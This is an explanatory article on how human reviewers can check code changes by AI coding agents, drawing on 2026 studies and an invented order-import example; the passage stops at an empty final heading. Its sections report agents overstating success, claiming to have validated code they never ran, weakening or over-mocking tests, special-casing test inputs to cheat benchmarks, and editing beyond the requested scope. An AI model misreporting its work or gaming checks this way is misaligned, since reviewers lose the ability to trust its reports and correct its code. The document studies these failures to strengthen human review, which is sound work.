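# How reviewers should verify AI-generated code changes beyond summaries and aggregate test metrics

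## What does a reviewer of an AI-written code change have to decide, and from what material?

Many software companies and open-source projects practice some form of code review, in which someone other than the author examines a change to a program, usually before it joins the team's shared code. The author may now be a coding agent instead of a person. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits code changes with little step-by-step direction. It submits its work much as a person would, as a pull request, which is a proposed code change for others to review before anyone merges it into the shared code.

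The change comes with a summary, which is the agent's own account of its work, and often a line of results from the test suite. The test suite is the project's set of automated checks on its code, each of which passes or fails. A reviewer can approve the change from the summary and test results alone. How safe that is depends on what each of them proves and what the reviewer could have learned from the other records of the work.

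### An invented example: the order import

Suppose a company sells through several outside websites, and a program imports each order into the company's own system. Some imports fail because a remote server does not reply in time (a timeout). An engineer asks a coding agent to stop the order import from failing on timeouts. The agent opens a pull request that reports "retries added, all 412 tests pass, failure rate down from 2.0% to 1.6%". A retry is another attempt at a step that has just failed.

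The two percentages come from a replay that ran the same 10,000 recorded orders through the old code and then the new code. 200 orders failed under the old code and 160 under the new. Each percentage is an aggregate metric, a single number computed over all cases. The agent's report has no figures for individual scenarios, which are defined classes of inputs or operating conditions whose results are counted separately. A colleague of the engineer now has to approve the pull request or send it back.

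### From task to merge

In its book on engineering practice, Google describes how a human author's change is usually reviewed. The author changes the code in a private workspace and uploads a snapshot with a description. The review tool then displays the diff, a line-by-line record of what the change adds, removes and alters. Reviewers comment on the diff and the author uploads new snapshots in reply, sometimes over several rounds, until a reviewer marks the change as "looks good to me". The author may commit the change to the shared code only after this approval.

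An agent's change takes nearly the same path. GitHub's *Research, plan, and iterate on code changes with Copilot cloud agent* describes the steps for GitHub's own agent. A person describes the task in a prompt and can ask for a plan first and correct it. The agent then edits the code on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the shared code untouched. The person opens the diff, asks for refinements in further prompts, and creates the pull request. Working with this agent used to mean opening a pull request, but GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced a change in March that allows much of the exchange to happen before one exists. A team can also have the agent start on a schedule, or whenever someone files a new issue (a written request or bug report), in which case no person initiates the individual run.

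### What the reviewer vouches for

By approving the change, the reviewer vouches that it does what was requested, that it breaks nothing else, and that the team can maintain it.

Google divides this judgment between roles, though one person often fills all of them. A fellow engineer checks that the code is comprehensible and "does what the author claims it does". Checking against the author's claim works well as long as the author understood the request. When the author is an agent, the claim and the request can differ. GitHub's page on responsible use of the agent warns that the code may appear valid and still not reflect what the developer intended, and its guide to reviewing AI-generated code has reviewers ask whether the code solves the right problem. In the invented example, the engineer asked for imports to stop failing on timeouts, and the agent reported retries and a lower overall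 failure rate. The reviewer has to find out whether this means that imports no longer fail on timeouts.

Breaking something else means causing a regression, where something that worked before the change fails after it. This is the hardest of the three to settle by reading, because the broken code may be in a file the change doesn't touch.

Maintenance is mainly the concern of the code's owners, the people responsible for that part of the program. Google's list of questions for them includes whether the change adds to the team's technical debt (shortcuts that create work later) and whether the team has the expertise to maintain it. Google also considers it more important for review to keep code understandable than to catch bugs, because people read code many more times than they write it. An agent's change can do what the engineer wanted and still be code that nobody on the team could repair.

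### Five materials

Up to five kinds of material bear on these decisions.

The task comes from the person who wanted the change, as an issue, a prompt or a series of prompts. Without it, the reviewer can judge whether the code works but not whether it is what that person wanted. GitHub advises people to include complete acceptance criteria, which describe what a good solution looks like. In the invented task, the engineer gave no such criteria and did not specify how long the import may wait or what should happen to an order when every attempt fails. The full set of prompts can also be hard to obtain later. In *Documenting AI-generated code commits*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) notes that tools differ too much for such data to be available in a standard form. He proposes that developers record the tool, the model and each prompt in the commit message, the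 note that accompanies every saved step of a change.

In the summary, the agent reports what it did and sometimes why. This helps a reviewer understand an unfamiliar change quickly, but the agent's account can be wrong. An unfaithful claim is a statement in a summary that the records of the work contradict or do not support.

Version-control software produces the diff by comparing two stored states of the code, so the agent wrote the new lines but did not decide which lines the diff marks as new. If the order-import diff contains no retry, the agent did not add one, however the summary is worded. The diff does not show how the code behaves when it runs.

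A reviewer can check the execution log to see whether the agent ran the 412 tests, and whether it did so before or after its last edit. The log, called a trajectory in research papers, lists the commands the agent ran, in order, with their outputs. The software that operates the agent records it as the agent works.

Test results come from a test runner, the program that executes the suite. They establish whether the code behaves as the tests require in the cases the tests try. Their value depends on who wrote the tests, which the line "all 412 tests pass" doesn't include. Researchers call a change that passes the tests used to judge it a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct. The replay belongs with the test results because it also measures the running code, but the reviewer of the order import has so far seen only the two percentages that the agent chose to report.

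### What two products put in front of the reviewer

A reviewer of a Copilot pull request sees the diff and a description. The agent writes the description itself and, according to GitHub's *Application card*, updates it with the changes it made once its first run ends. Since March 2026, each of the agent's commits has also carried a permanent link to the full session log, as GitHub announced in *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026). GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains that anyone with access to the repository can open these sessions by default, and that the log contains the tools the agent used and its "internal reasoning". Only the tool calls and their outputs record what the agent did, because the reasoning, like the description, is text the agent wrote.

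Of the five kinds of material, test results are the least certain to be available. The agent can run tests in its own temporary environment while it works. Many projects also use continuous integration, which automatically runs the project's own checks on every proposed change. On GitHub these checks commonly run as "workflows", and according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, they do not start by default when Copilot pushes changes to a pull request. Because workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets, a person must first inspect the change and press a button to let them run, unless the team has turned off that safeguard. A reviewer who opens the pull request before then may find no test results except those from the agent's own runs.

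If a repository requires approvals, GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the work. Someone else must approve the change, and that person may know the task only from what the requester wrote down.

Jules, Google's coding agent, shows the person who set the task an activity feed. According to Google's *Reviewing code changes*, the feed lists each completed step with a description and any outputs or errors. A panel beside it shows the full diff for the files that Jules modified or added to. At the end, Jules provides a summary with the files changed, the total running time, the number of lines added or changed, the branch name and the commit message. That list doesn't include test results, so anyone who wants them has to look in the feed. The person can then publish the work as a pull request with Jules as its creator. Google doesn't mention a link from the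 pull request back to the feed, which matters if the reviewer isn't the person who watched it.

### What changes when the author is an agent

Besides the five materials, reviewers of human work have always used what they know of the author's earlier contributions, the author's familiarity with this part of the program, and how the author responds to questions. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners about how they review human and AI-authored pull requests. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, they argue that these signals about the author become less direct when an agent wrote the code. The reviewer may not know whether the person who submitted the change understands it. The paper calls this an evidence-ownership problem, because someone has to be able to substantiate the claims behind a change and it is unclear who. In the invented example, the engineer may have written one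 sentence of instruction and read nothing since. If asked why the import retries as often as it does, the engineer could do little more than pass the question to the agent.

The materials are also less independent than they look, because the same system may have written the code, the tests and the summary. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), a study of real software projects, found that agents are more likely than other authors to modify tests as well as the code under test. A person who writes all three can also carry a misreading of the task into each, but an agent can keep adjusting its code and tests until they match, with nobody watching. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports on a system that works this way, writing tests and refining its code against them. In most of its failures, the finished code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's tests, which the researchers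 had held back. Agreement between an agent's code, tests and summary is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three separate sources.

The reviewer must therefore rely more on their own understanding. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (May 2026), Spinellis argues that working on code with AI assistance takes a better understanding of the system than working without it. He reasons that a programmer working unaided on a non-trivial task in unfamiliar code must first understand the code, or the attempt will most likely fail. He calls this a built-in "control gate", because people who do not understand the code cannot contribute. A reviewer of an AI-generated change that has already passed continuous integration faces no such gate. The change works well enough to pass, and the reviewer has no objective way to tell whether they have understood it.

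Reviewers must then judge their own understanding, and Spinellis cites psychological research showing that people do this badly. People with little competence tend to overrate it, because judging a performance takes the same skills as the performance itself (the Dunning-Kruger effect). People also believe they can explain mechanisms such as sewing machines and can openers far better than they can (the "illusion of explanatory depth"). This overconfidence is greater for explanations, which code reviewers need most, than for plain facts. Spinellis adds that a second person, thinking differently, will often notice a human's mistakes, whereas a language model generates the most probable continuation and so produces faulty code that looks right. He also says that people who receive recommendations from an automated system tend to check less themselves, so they accept wrong suggestions and overlook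 what the system left out.

The gate only ever applied to authors, and people have always been able to approve a colleague's change without understanding it. But the gate more or less guaranteed that at least one person understood the change. With an agent as author, the reviewer may be the first person who needs to understand it, and nothing forces them to. A serious weakness of this argument is that Spinellis's evidence comes mostly from outside programming and he measured no reviewers. Rahman and colleagues summarise an experiment that offers more direct evidence, in which Singh and colleagues had 385 developers decide whether to accept code revisions labelled as human or AI work. The label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. That fits the part of the argument about understanding, but doesn't support the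 idea that reviewers relax merely because a machine is the author.

A code change can pass its tests and still leave a reviewer much to judge. *Why agentic AI needs better experts* (Spinellis, 2026) describes a session in which Spinellis used OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.5, to change how an open-source version of the text-editing program sed handles its data. The change touched 13 files, inserting 1,740 lines and deleting 609. The code compiled and ran at every stage, and the project had a large test suite to guide the agent, but 61 of Spinellis's 78 prompts still asked for improvements. One asked the agent to fix a function that remeasured its output every time it added an item, so that the running time grew with the square of the number of items. Another asked it to revert an unnecessary change to an existing function. These counts come from a single session and were made by the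 person who ran it. Many of the requests were for comments or extra tests, some to fill gaps that existed before the agent started. Spinellis expects a more capable or better-configured agent to handle many of these improvements unprompted. But he could ask for a faster function only because he knew the program well enough to see that the existing one was slow.

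## How far can the agent's own summary be believed?

The summary is the quickest of the five materials to read, and it consists entirely of the agent's own statements. In 2026, several research groups compared such summaries with other records of the work. The error rates they reported range from under 2% to more than a third, mostly because the groups counted different things as errors.

### Summaries checked against session records

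*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found the highest rate. It used a collection of real working sessions between developers and coding agents, described in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Open-source developers install a tool that records their sessions, and agree to publish the recordings alongside their code. Each recording contains the developer's prompts, the agent's replies, and the commands the agent ran with their outputs, so a researcher can compare what an agent reported with what it did.

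Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and, from each session that had one, took one complete report, meaning a summary the agent gives at some point in the conversation. After they excluded reports that were out of scope or that they could not classify, 435 remained. One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and a second author verified the labels. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it, but a missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful.

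Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had exactly one, 43 had two, and 57 had three or more. Because a single unfaithful claim was enough to count a report, the 37.24% doesn't measure how much of what agents write is false. Most reports contained several claims. In the 409 reports also used to test an automatic detector, the researchers could determine whether 2,356 claims were faithful, an average of nearly six per report.

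Yang and colleagues describe the figure as a property of their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat. If the reports were a simple random sample, sampling error alone would give a range of about 33% to 42%, but a report from a session with many reports had a smaller chance of selection. The developers who record sessions are also a biased group, made up of early adopters working in public. Most of them use Anthropic's Claude Code, which accounts for 85% of the sessions in SWE-chat's April 2026 release and 69% in the September release. If a developer throws away everything the agent produced, the session may leave no recording, so some of the worst work is probably missing.

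### What agents get wrong about their own work

Yang and colleagues sorted false claims into kinds using a separate collection of claims that the agent itself had taken back. They started from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), in which Tang, Chen and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions for episodes where a developer objected to what an agent had done. The agent had misreported the state of its own work in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes they found. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of these objections per developer message fell, but the share that involved misreporting rose.

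From 1,221 of these annotations, Yang and colleagues kept the cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. That left 395 claims, 339 of which had good enough records to establish exactly what was wrong. Some claims have more than one label, so the shares below add up to more than 100%.

| Category | Subtype | Claims | Share of 339 |
|---|---|---|---|
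| Overstated task success: 235 claims (69.3%) | Calling work complete when a required part is missing | 110 | 32.4% |
| | Promising behaviour under a condition the code does not handle | 71 | 20.9% |
| | Treating an edit or a partial check as proof that something works | 56 | 16.5% |
| Misreported observations: 45 claims (13.3%) | Wrong outcome of a check | 21 | 6.2% |
| | Wrong account of whether or when an action happened, or what it changed | 13 | 3.8% |
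| | Wrong quantity | 11 | 3.2% |
| Faulty technical explanations: 42 claims (12.4%) | Presenting a possible cause as the established one | 25 | 7.4% |
| | Stating an incorrect rule about how a tool or program behaves | 17 | 5.0% |
| Misattributed evidence: 28 claims (8.3%) | Crediting work or results to the wrong feature or component | 13 | 3.8% |
| | Crediting work or results to the wrong version | 12 | 3.5% |
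| | Naming the wrong source for a piece of information | 3 | 0.9% |

An agent's claim of success can be false even when it has made the changes it describes. In one case, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a database setup routine and wrote, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The indexers are parts of the program that read those tables. The user restarted the server and got the same errors.

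The agent went back to the routine only after the user challenged the claim. The routine handled the instructions for creating tables in chunks, and it discarded any chunk that began with a comment, a note for human readers that the database ignores. Every chunk began with a comment, so the routine created no tables. The agent had added the calls, as it reported, but it had no evidence that they created any tables.

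In another case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a branch and reported "Done". But the pull request the user cared about was tied to a different branch, in another contributor's copy of the project, and still had conflicts. In a third case, the agent said a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. In other cases, an agent edited code that some paths through the program bypassed, or concluded more from a command's output than the output supported.

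Only 13 of the 339 claims were wrong about whether or when an action took place, or what it changed. A reviewer who confirms that the agent took the actions it lists would therefore catch few of these errors. Most of them are in what the agent says its actions achieved.

The shares come from errors that a user noticed and the agent conceded. Users can easily notice that a program still crashes after the agent has called it fixed, but they may never challenge a wrong explanation of the crash. Overstated success may therefore make up a larger share of these errors than of all unfaithful claims. The agents also varied little, since Claude models wrote 94.9% of the responses that Tang and colleagues annotated in SWE-chat, from sessions between January and April 2026.

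### What a false claim costs once somebody notices

Yang and colleagues could trace what happened after a false claim in 286 cases. Users sent a mean of 4.29 further messages (median 3) to resolve the claim, and nine or more in the worst tenth of cases. The agent spent a mean of 12.71 minutes (median 5.57) responding and running commands. These times exclude the gap between an agent's reply and the user's next message, so any time the developer spent reading, restarting servers and trying things again is additional.

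Sometimes an error had to be corrected outside the conversation too. One agent reported that a project's list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had added four tasks and the total was 10. The agent had also written the wrong total into a project file, so that file had to be corrected through a pull request.

In these cases, 40.28% of users' messages expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. The figure was still 30.71% when the message in which the user first objected was excluded. A language model labelled the messages for emotion, and the researchers reviewed the labels. The false claim may not explain all of this dissatisfaction, because broken software annoys people whatever the agent has said about it.

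All of these users caught the error during the session, so these numbers don't include the harm from false claims that survive review and reach the shared code.

### Pull request descriptions checked against the diff

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a far lower rate. They examined 23,247 closed pull requests by five agents, taken from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests on GitHub. With so many, they could not read each one, so they computed a score for how well the description fits the change:

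s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file types + 0.3 × task type

Each part ranges from 0 to 1. Scope measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. File types measures whether the agent modified the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests or documentation. Task type measures whether the wording suits the type of task, such as a bug fix. The researchers marked a pull request as highly inconsistent if it scored below 0.61.

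Under these weights, a description that fails completely on file types but is otherwise perfect scores 0.60, just under the threshold, while one that fails completely on only scope or only task type scores 0.70 and passes. In the invented order import example, the agent's line "all 412 tests pass" mentions tests, so if the agent changed no test files, this might be scored as an inconsistency even though the line could be true. A false claim that the retries had fixed the timeouts would not lower the score, because it mentions no files and sounds like a bug fix.

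In total, 406 pull requests (1.7%) fell below the threshold. To test the score, the researchers had labelled 600 pull requests by hand. About three in four of the pull requests it flagged were clearly misaligned (precision 0.742), and it missed nearly half of the clearly misaligned ones (recall 0.548). Correcting for both errors would raise the 1.7% to roughly 2.4%. This estimate is imprecise because the researchers chose the 600 to cover the whole range of scores, not purely at random.

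The researchers classified 432 pull requests by hand, this time including partly misaligned ones, and identified eight types of mismatch. In 45.4% of the pull requests, the description claimed changes that the agent had not implemented. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was generic or placeholder text. The other five types made up the remaining 13.8%.

The share of pull requests that were flagged averaged 1.7% but varied widely by agent. It was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot, 4.5% for Cursor, 0.9% for Claude Code, 0.8% for OpenAI's Codex and 0.4% for Devin. The average mostly reflects Codex, which wrote 72% of all the pull requests. Claude Code's figure is based on two flagged pull requests out of 220.

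Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the highly inconsistent pull requests and 80.0% of the others. A good deal of this gap comes from one agent, so the gap alone doesn't show that reviewers punish a bad description. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 highly inconsistent pull requests, and maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the published figures give acceptance rates of roughly 62% and 82%. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff is not empty and to watch for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it", which suggests a possible reason for Copilot's low rate. Copilot may have opened some of these pull requests before doing the work and never finished them, and maintainers would close those whatever they thought of the description. Still, the association between inconsistency and rejection persisted in a statistical model that accounted for the agent,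 the task type and the size of the change.

### Why 1.7% and 37.24% can both be right

Gong and colleagues examined pull request titles and descriptions, which mostly describe a code change. Yang and colleagues examined reports from working sessions, in which agents also make claims about tests they ran, versions they deployed and causes they identified. These reports are longer and more varied, so agents have more chances to get something wrong.

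The studies also used different records. Gong and colleagues' score used only how much code the diff changed and in which kinds of file, while Yang and colleagues read the commands and their outputs. Checking the database case requires commands and outputs too. If it had been a pull request, the description and the diff would both have shown new setup calls, so the score would have flagged little.

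Finally, Yang and colleagues used a much stricter label than Gong and colleagues. They applied it to any report with an unsupported claim, even if the rest was accurate. When Gong and colleagues calibrated their score, they treated partly misaligned descriptions as aligned so that the score would pick out only clear failures.

Baumann and colleagues cite another analysis of SWE-chat, by the AI research organisation Transluce, which found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of sessions. The same source of data therefore yields 1.8% or 37.24%, depending on what one counts. Yang and colleagues' definition is the relevant one for a reviewer who wants to know whether every claim in a summary holds. Gong and colleagues' definition is closer to measuring how often a description is so inaccurate that a glance at the list of changed files would expose it.

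### Why a description can match the diff and still be false

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*. They also used AIDev, in a version they downloaded in November 2025, so the agents are about a year old or older. They compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. To measure how closely each description matched the changed lines, they used CodeBERT, a language model trained on English and code that turns a text into a list of numbers. Texts with related meanings get similar lists, and the maximum similarity is 1. The average similarity was 0.936 for agents and 0.929 for people. When they compared only shared words, the averages were 0.12 and 0.10, which is unsurprising when one text is in English and the other in a programming language.

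By this measure, agents describe their changes about as well as people do, but the measure is mainly sensitive to topic. "The import retries after every timeout" and "the import retries after some timeouts" would probably score almost the same against the same diff, though the difference may be what the reviewer needs to know. The similarity score also can't detect false claims about anything outside the diff, such as whether the tests ran or whether the tables exist. Half of the agents' scores lie between 0.914 and 0.961, so the scale barely separates one pull request from another.

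Gong and colleagues tested a similarity measure of this kind with a different model. It flagged 60% of all pull requests as inconsistent, but on the 600 they had labelled by hand, only about one flag in twelve was correct (a precision of 0.083). High average similarity does rule out the possibility that agents routinely write descriptions unrelated to their code, but it is little help in judging whether a particular sentence is true. Ogenrwot and Businge also studied only merged pull requests, which leaves out the ones that maintainers rejected.

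### Claims of completion and admissions of failure

Some of an agent's claims are more doubtful than others. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build, extend or tune other AI agents, using five models from 2026. They compared 61 final reports, 42 on building and 19 on tuning, with the record of what each coding agent had done, the files it delivered and the feedback it received.

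In 40 of the 61, the agent said the work was complete, and the records contradicted nine of those claims (22.5%). In the other 21, the agent acknowledged that the work was partial or had failed, and the records contradicted none of them.

In most of the contradicted building reports, the agent vouched for code it had never run in its final form. One agent reported that its program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. Another said its work was complete and validated and that all citations resolved, one round after receiving feedback that there were no matching citations.

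If the nine contradictions had fallen at random among the 61 reports, there would have been slightly under a 2% chance that none landed among the 21 modest reports, so luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. Modest reports also contain fewer claims that a record could contradict. The test was lenient towards the confident reports, because the researchers did not count a product's later failures on cases the agent had never seen. On such cases the products of the building tasks averaged 11.2 points out of 100, so many of the 31 uncontradicted claims of completion must have accompanied work that was far from complete by the customer's standard.

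Even so, the direction agrees with Yang and colleagues' collection, where overstated success was by far the largest category. It seems reasonable for reviewers to accept an agent's report that something is unfinished and start there, but to ask for evidence when it reports success. Reporting that one part is unfinished doesn't make the rest of the summary reliable.

### Using the summary as a list of claims

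In the invented example, the agent's line contains three claims, which the reviewer can check against the diff, the execution log and the replay, respectively. The agent doesn't claim that imports have stopped failing on timeouts, but a hurried reader may well assume it does.

Yang and colleagues propose a question for each of their four categories. If the agent reports success, which required outcome has it established, and under which conditions? If it reports a number or a result, what does the record show? If it cites evidence, does that evidence belong to this version and this part of the program? If it gives a cause, what rules out other causes? They advise reviewers to focus on the claims that determine what gets merged or deployed. A wrong statement about which version contains a fix needs immediate correction, while a wrong count of pending tasks can usually wait.

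A team can also ask its agents for summaries that are easier to check. Yang and colleagues suggest that, for each claim of success, the agent should state the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. For the order import, the agent would have had to say that 160 orders still failed and whether it had found out why. Nobody has tested whether such summaries lead to better decisions.

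A reviewer can also use the summary to decide where to look first, since it describes which parts of the program the agent reports changing and the problem it reports solving. But the summary can't serve as a complete list of changes. In 22.0% of the mismatched pull requests that Gong and colleagues classified, the description left out significant changes, which a reviewer who checks only the agent's claims would miss.

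## What should a reviewer look for in the diff?

A diff lists a change file by file, and every edit can look sensible even when the change as a whole misses the task. In the procedure below, the reviewer therefore starts with the task before opening the diff, and ends by reading code that the agent didn't change. Each step is based on measurements of agents' changes and on documented failures, but the procedure as a whole is untested.

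### Write down what should change, then read the list of files

Before reading the agent's summary, the reviewer makes a short list of the edits the task should require. Someone who reads the summary first can easily check the diff against it and forget to ask whether the changes described are enough to complete the task.

For the hypothetical order import, the list might include a retry around the step that times out, a limit on attempts, a decision about orders that still fail after the last attempt, and a test that simulates a slow server. The task doesn't call for changing which records the program imports.

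The reviewer then compares this list with the names of the changed files. A missing file may mean the work is unfinished, and an unexpected one may mean the agent did something nobody requested. Tang and colleagues found that, among episodes where developers objected to an agent's work, the agent went beyond the stated scope in 10.20% and broke an explicit constraint in 38.33%. These percentages don't apply to all sessions.

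*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) reports a more direct test, in which three Claude models had to review and fix five pull requests that were already correct, with 25 runs per model. Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary code edits in 16 runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all 25. Fable 5.1 did so in 20 and deleted the feature in the other five. The instruction to fix something probably encouraged this, because the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs where an automated checker reported nothing to act on.

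Unrequested edits also appear inside the expected files. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 6,728 patches by 18 models that had passed the tests for their tasks. They removed each block of changed lines in turn, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On average, 11% of the code blocks in a patch were unneeded, and 89% of the unneeded blocks they probed changed how the program behaved, for example by raising or suppressing an error on nearby inputs.

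When the researchers planted small bugs, the tests the agents had added caught 73.2% of those in needed code but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code. Reviewers can't find most of the unneeded code by looking for leftover debugging lines, because the agents wrote 83% of the unneeded blocks while writing the fix itself.

By the same measure, about 14% of the code blocks in developers' own patches for these tasks were also unneeded. Some blocks may serve a purpose that the tests don't cover, so the 11% is an upper limit on true excess. But developers' patches had a smaller share of unneeded blocks than the AI-generated ones when Goel and colleagues also counted a block as needed if it changed behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch.

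### How agents' diffs differ from people's

Much of the extra length in an agent's diff can be tests. The median model in that study changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer had, but only 0.86 times as many when the researchers counted code alone. Of the extra edits, 61% were in tests, 21% in code and 13% in documentation. On a second set of longer tasks, mostly new features, however, code made up 58% of the extra edits. Reviewers can therefore learn more from the size of a diff if they count tests separately.

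Studies of older agents found narrower changes. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) compared agents' pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 with people's. The median agent pull request had one commit and touched three files in one directory, compared with two commits and four files in two directories for people. The number of changed lines was nearly the same, at 90 for agents and 88 for people. Ogenrwot and Businge likewise found that people's merged pull requests tended to have more commits, touch more files and delete more lines than agents' did.

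*How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026), on the other hand, found that agents' changes were larger than people's, with a median of 130.5 changed lines compared with 81, and three commits compared with two. That study covers only pull requests meant to improve performance, so the contrast doesn't establish that agents' changes have grown.

The difference in deletions may matter more to a reviewer than the difference in size. An agent that adds a new way of doing something and leaves the old one in place creates two versions that have to stay consistent. The code agents add also tends to have a shorter life. Pham and Ghaleb found that developers or agents later removed 7.33% of the functions and classes that agents had introduced, after a median of three days, and 4.10% of those that people had introduced, after a median of 34 days. They suggest this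 is partly because agents do more work on documentation and tests, which change quickly anyway.

### Read tests, configuration, dependencies and permissions first

Reviewers should read changes to tests, configuration and permissions before the main code, because a line or two in these files can change what the rest of the evidence means. If the agent edited the tests, "all tests pass" means only that the code passes the edited versions. A configuration change can switch off a check or alter behaviour throughout the program. A new permission widens what the program can read or write, even if the current code doesn't use it.

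When a change adds a dependency, the diff may show only the package's name and version, not its code. GitHub advises reviewers to confirm that the package exists, is maintained and has a licence that fits the project. AI tools sometimes invent package names, and an attacker could publish a malicious package under one of those names.

An agent can make a test check less in several ways that leave the test results looking fine. It may remove an assertion, the statement that compares a result with the expected one, or mark the test as skipped so that it no longer runs. It may also leave the test unchanged and special-case its input, by writing code that recognises the input and returns the expected answer without computing it.

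*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement of altered tests. It compares 18,375 pull requests that show signs of agent involvement with 95,759 that don't, all merged between January 2025 and April 2026 in 391 Java projects. The agent-supported pull requests left 0.79% of the existing tests they modified without any assertions of their own, compared with 0.49% for the others. In a typical project, both groups removed or rewrote at least one assertion in about 14% of the tests they modified, and the agent-supported pull requests deleted tests less often.

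The researchers conclude that their data don't show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do. The complete losses were concentrated in a few projects, and some may be harmless, because a developer can move a test's assertions into a shared helper. The researchers also did not distinguish rewritten assertions that were stricter than the originals from those that were more lenient. The sample contains only merged changes, so it leaves out any weakened test that led a reviewer to reject the pull request.

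Mocks can also make a test check less, in a way that is harder to notice. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a server, and a test that uses one is evidence about the real program only if the mock behaves like the real component. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, 36% of agents' commits that touched tests added mocks, compared with 26% of other authors'. A test for the invented order import could use a mock server that always replies on the second attempt, and it would then pass no matter how long the real server went without replying.

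Estimates of how often agents special-case values come mainly from benchmarks. *EvilGenie* (2025) cites results from ImpossibleBench, which sets tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. The cheating rate was around 0% for GPT-5 and around 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. *EvilGenie* itself found higher rates but far fewer edited tests. It also notes that an incorrect solution can pass even held-out tests. Both models date from 2025 and the tasks are artificial, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often a current agent cheats in a pull request.

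For each test the agent changed, the reviewer can ask what faulty behaviour the old version would catch and the new one would miss. A new test should also fail on the code as it was before the change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) used this check on agents' performance fixes, because a test that passes before the fix doesn't protect the improvement.

### Follow each condition to the inputs that avoid the new behaviour

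In the main code, the reviewer looks for every new condition, default value, early return (where a function stops before its last line) and error path. For each one, the reviewer checks which inputs now skip the intended behaviour. Readers tend to follow the path where everything works, which the agent has usually written correctly.

Case r7156 from Yang and colleagues shows how code for the right behaviour can be present and still not run. A database needed the same indexes, which speed up searches, on newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables. Two tests that compared indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete". But if a table's primary or foreign key already consisted of several columns, the function returned before it reached the code that ensures the indexes exist, so the table could be left without them. In the diff, a reviewer would have seen code that creates the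 right indexes and a passing test for it, but the fault was in the order of the steps.

Case r5362 concerned a tool that lets developers restore earlier working sessions on a branch. Its list of sessions was supposed to exclude those that already belonged to the main branch. The agent added a lookup to collect the main branch's sessions and a loop to filter them out, and the tests passed. But if the latest commit on the branch contained a saved checkpoint, an earlier return skipped the lookup, so the filter had nothing to compare against and was disabled. The lookup and the loop were both sensible, and a reader could see the problem only by asking what the loop receives when the lookup doesn't run.

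Diffs usually show only a few unchanged lines around each edit, so an early return well above the edited lines may not appear. For a function with several exits, the reviewer needs to open the whole file.

### Search for what should have changed but did not

The last step is to search the rest of the program for callers of the changed code, other implementations of the same behaviour, and places on the list of expected edits that the agent didn't change. Keleher explains from experience in *How I Review LLM-generated Code* that a diff doesn't show the places the model failed to update. Keleher usually trusts the diff when reviewing a colleague's work, but downloads a model's changes and follows the logic through the files.

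In case r7419, a user wanted a search page to show all serious findings. The agent raised the default number of results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh and search again. The change didn't affect the page because both of its search paths still requested 100 results, which overrode the default. The diff would have looked right because it raised a number that was too low to one that was high enough, in a setting with the right name. The overriding code was in places the agent had not edited, but a reviewer would have found it by searching for the function's callers.

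In case r7420, the task was to let users pick a domain from a dropdown menu. The agent changed a form and its server code, the program built successfully, and the agent reported "All changes are in place". But the same page also had controls for adding and editing entries directly in a list, and these still used plain text boxes. A reviewer reading the diff would have seen a complete dropdown with matching server code. They could have found the remaining text boxes by opening the page or searching for other places where users enter a domain.

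Yang and colleagues did not test whether reviewers would have missed these four faults, so the explanations of why each diff looked right are inferences from what the code did.

Reviewers of agents' pull requests sometimes look at code outside the diff. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) used an automatic method to find comments that name such code, and found them in 6.5% of 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests. In one example, an agent had written documentation around one function, and the reviewer pointed to a more commonly used function in a file the agent had not touched. The odds of such a comment rose by a factor of 1.35 for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the project. Comments on people's pull requests followed a similar pattern, so looking beyond the diff seems to be a general need in larger projects more than one specific to agents' work. The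 6.5% figure probably understates how often reviewers do this, because the method misses many references and reviewers may search widely without finding anything to comment on.

### The order import, read this way

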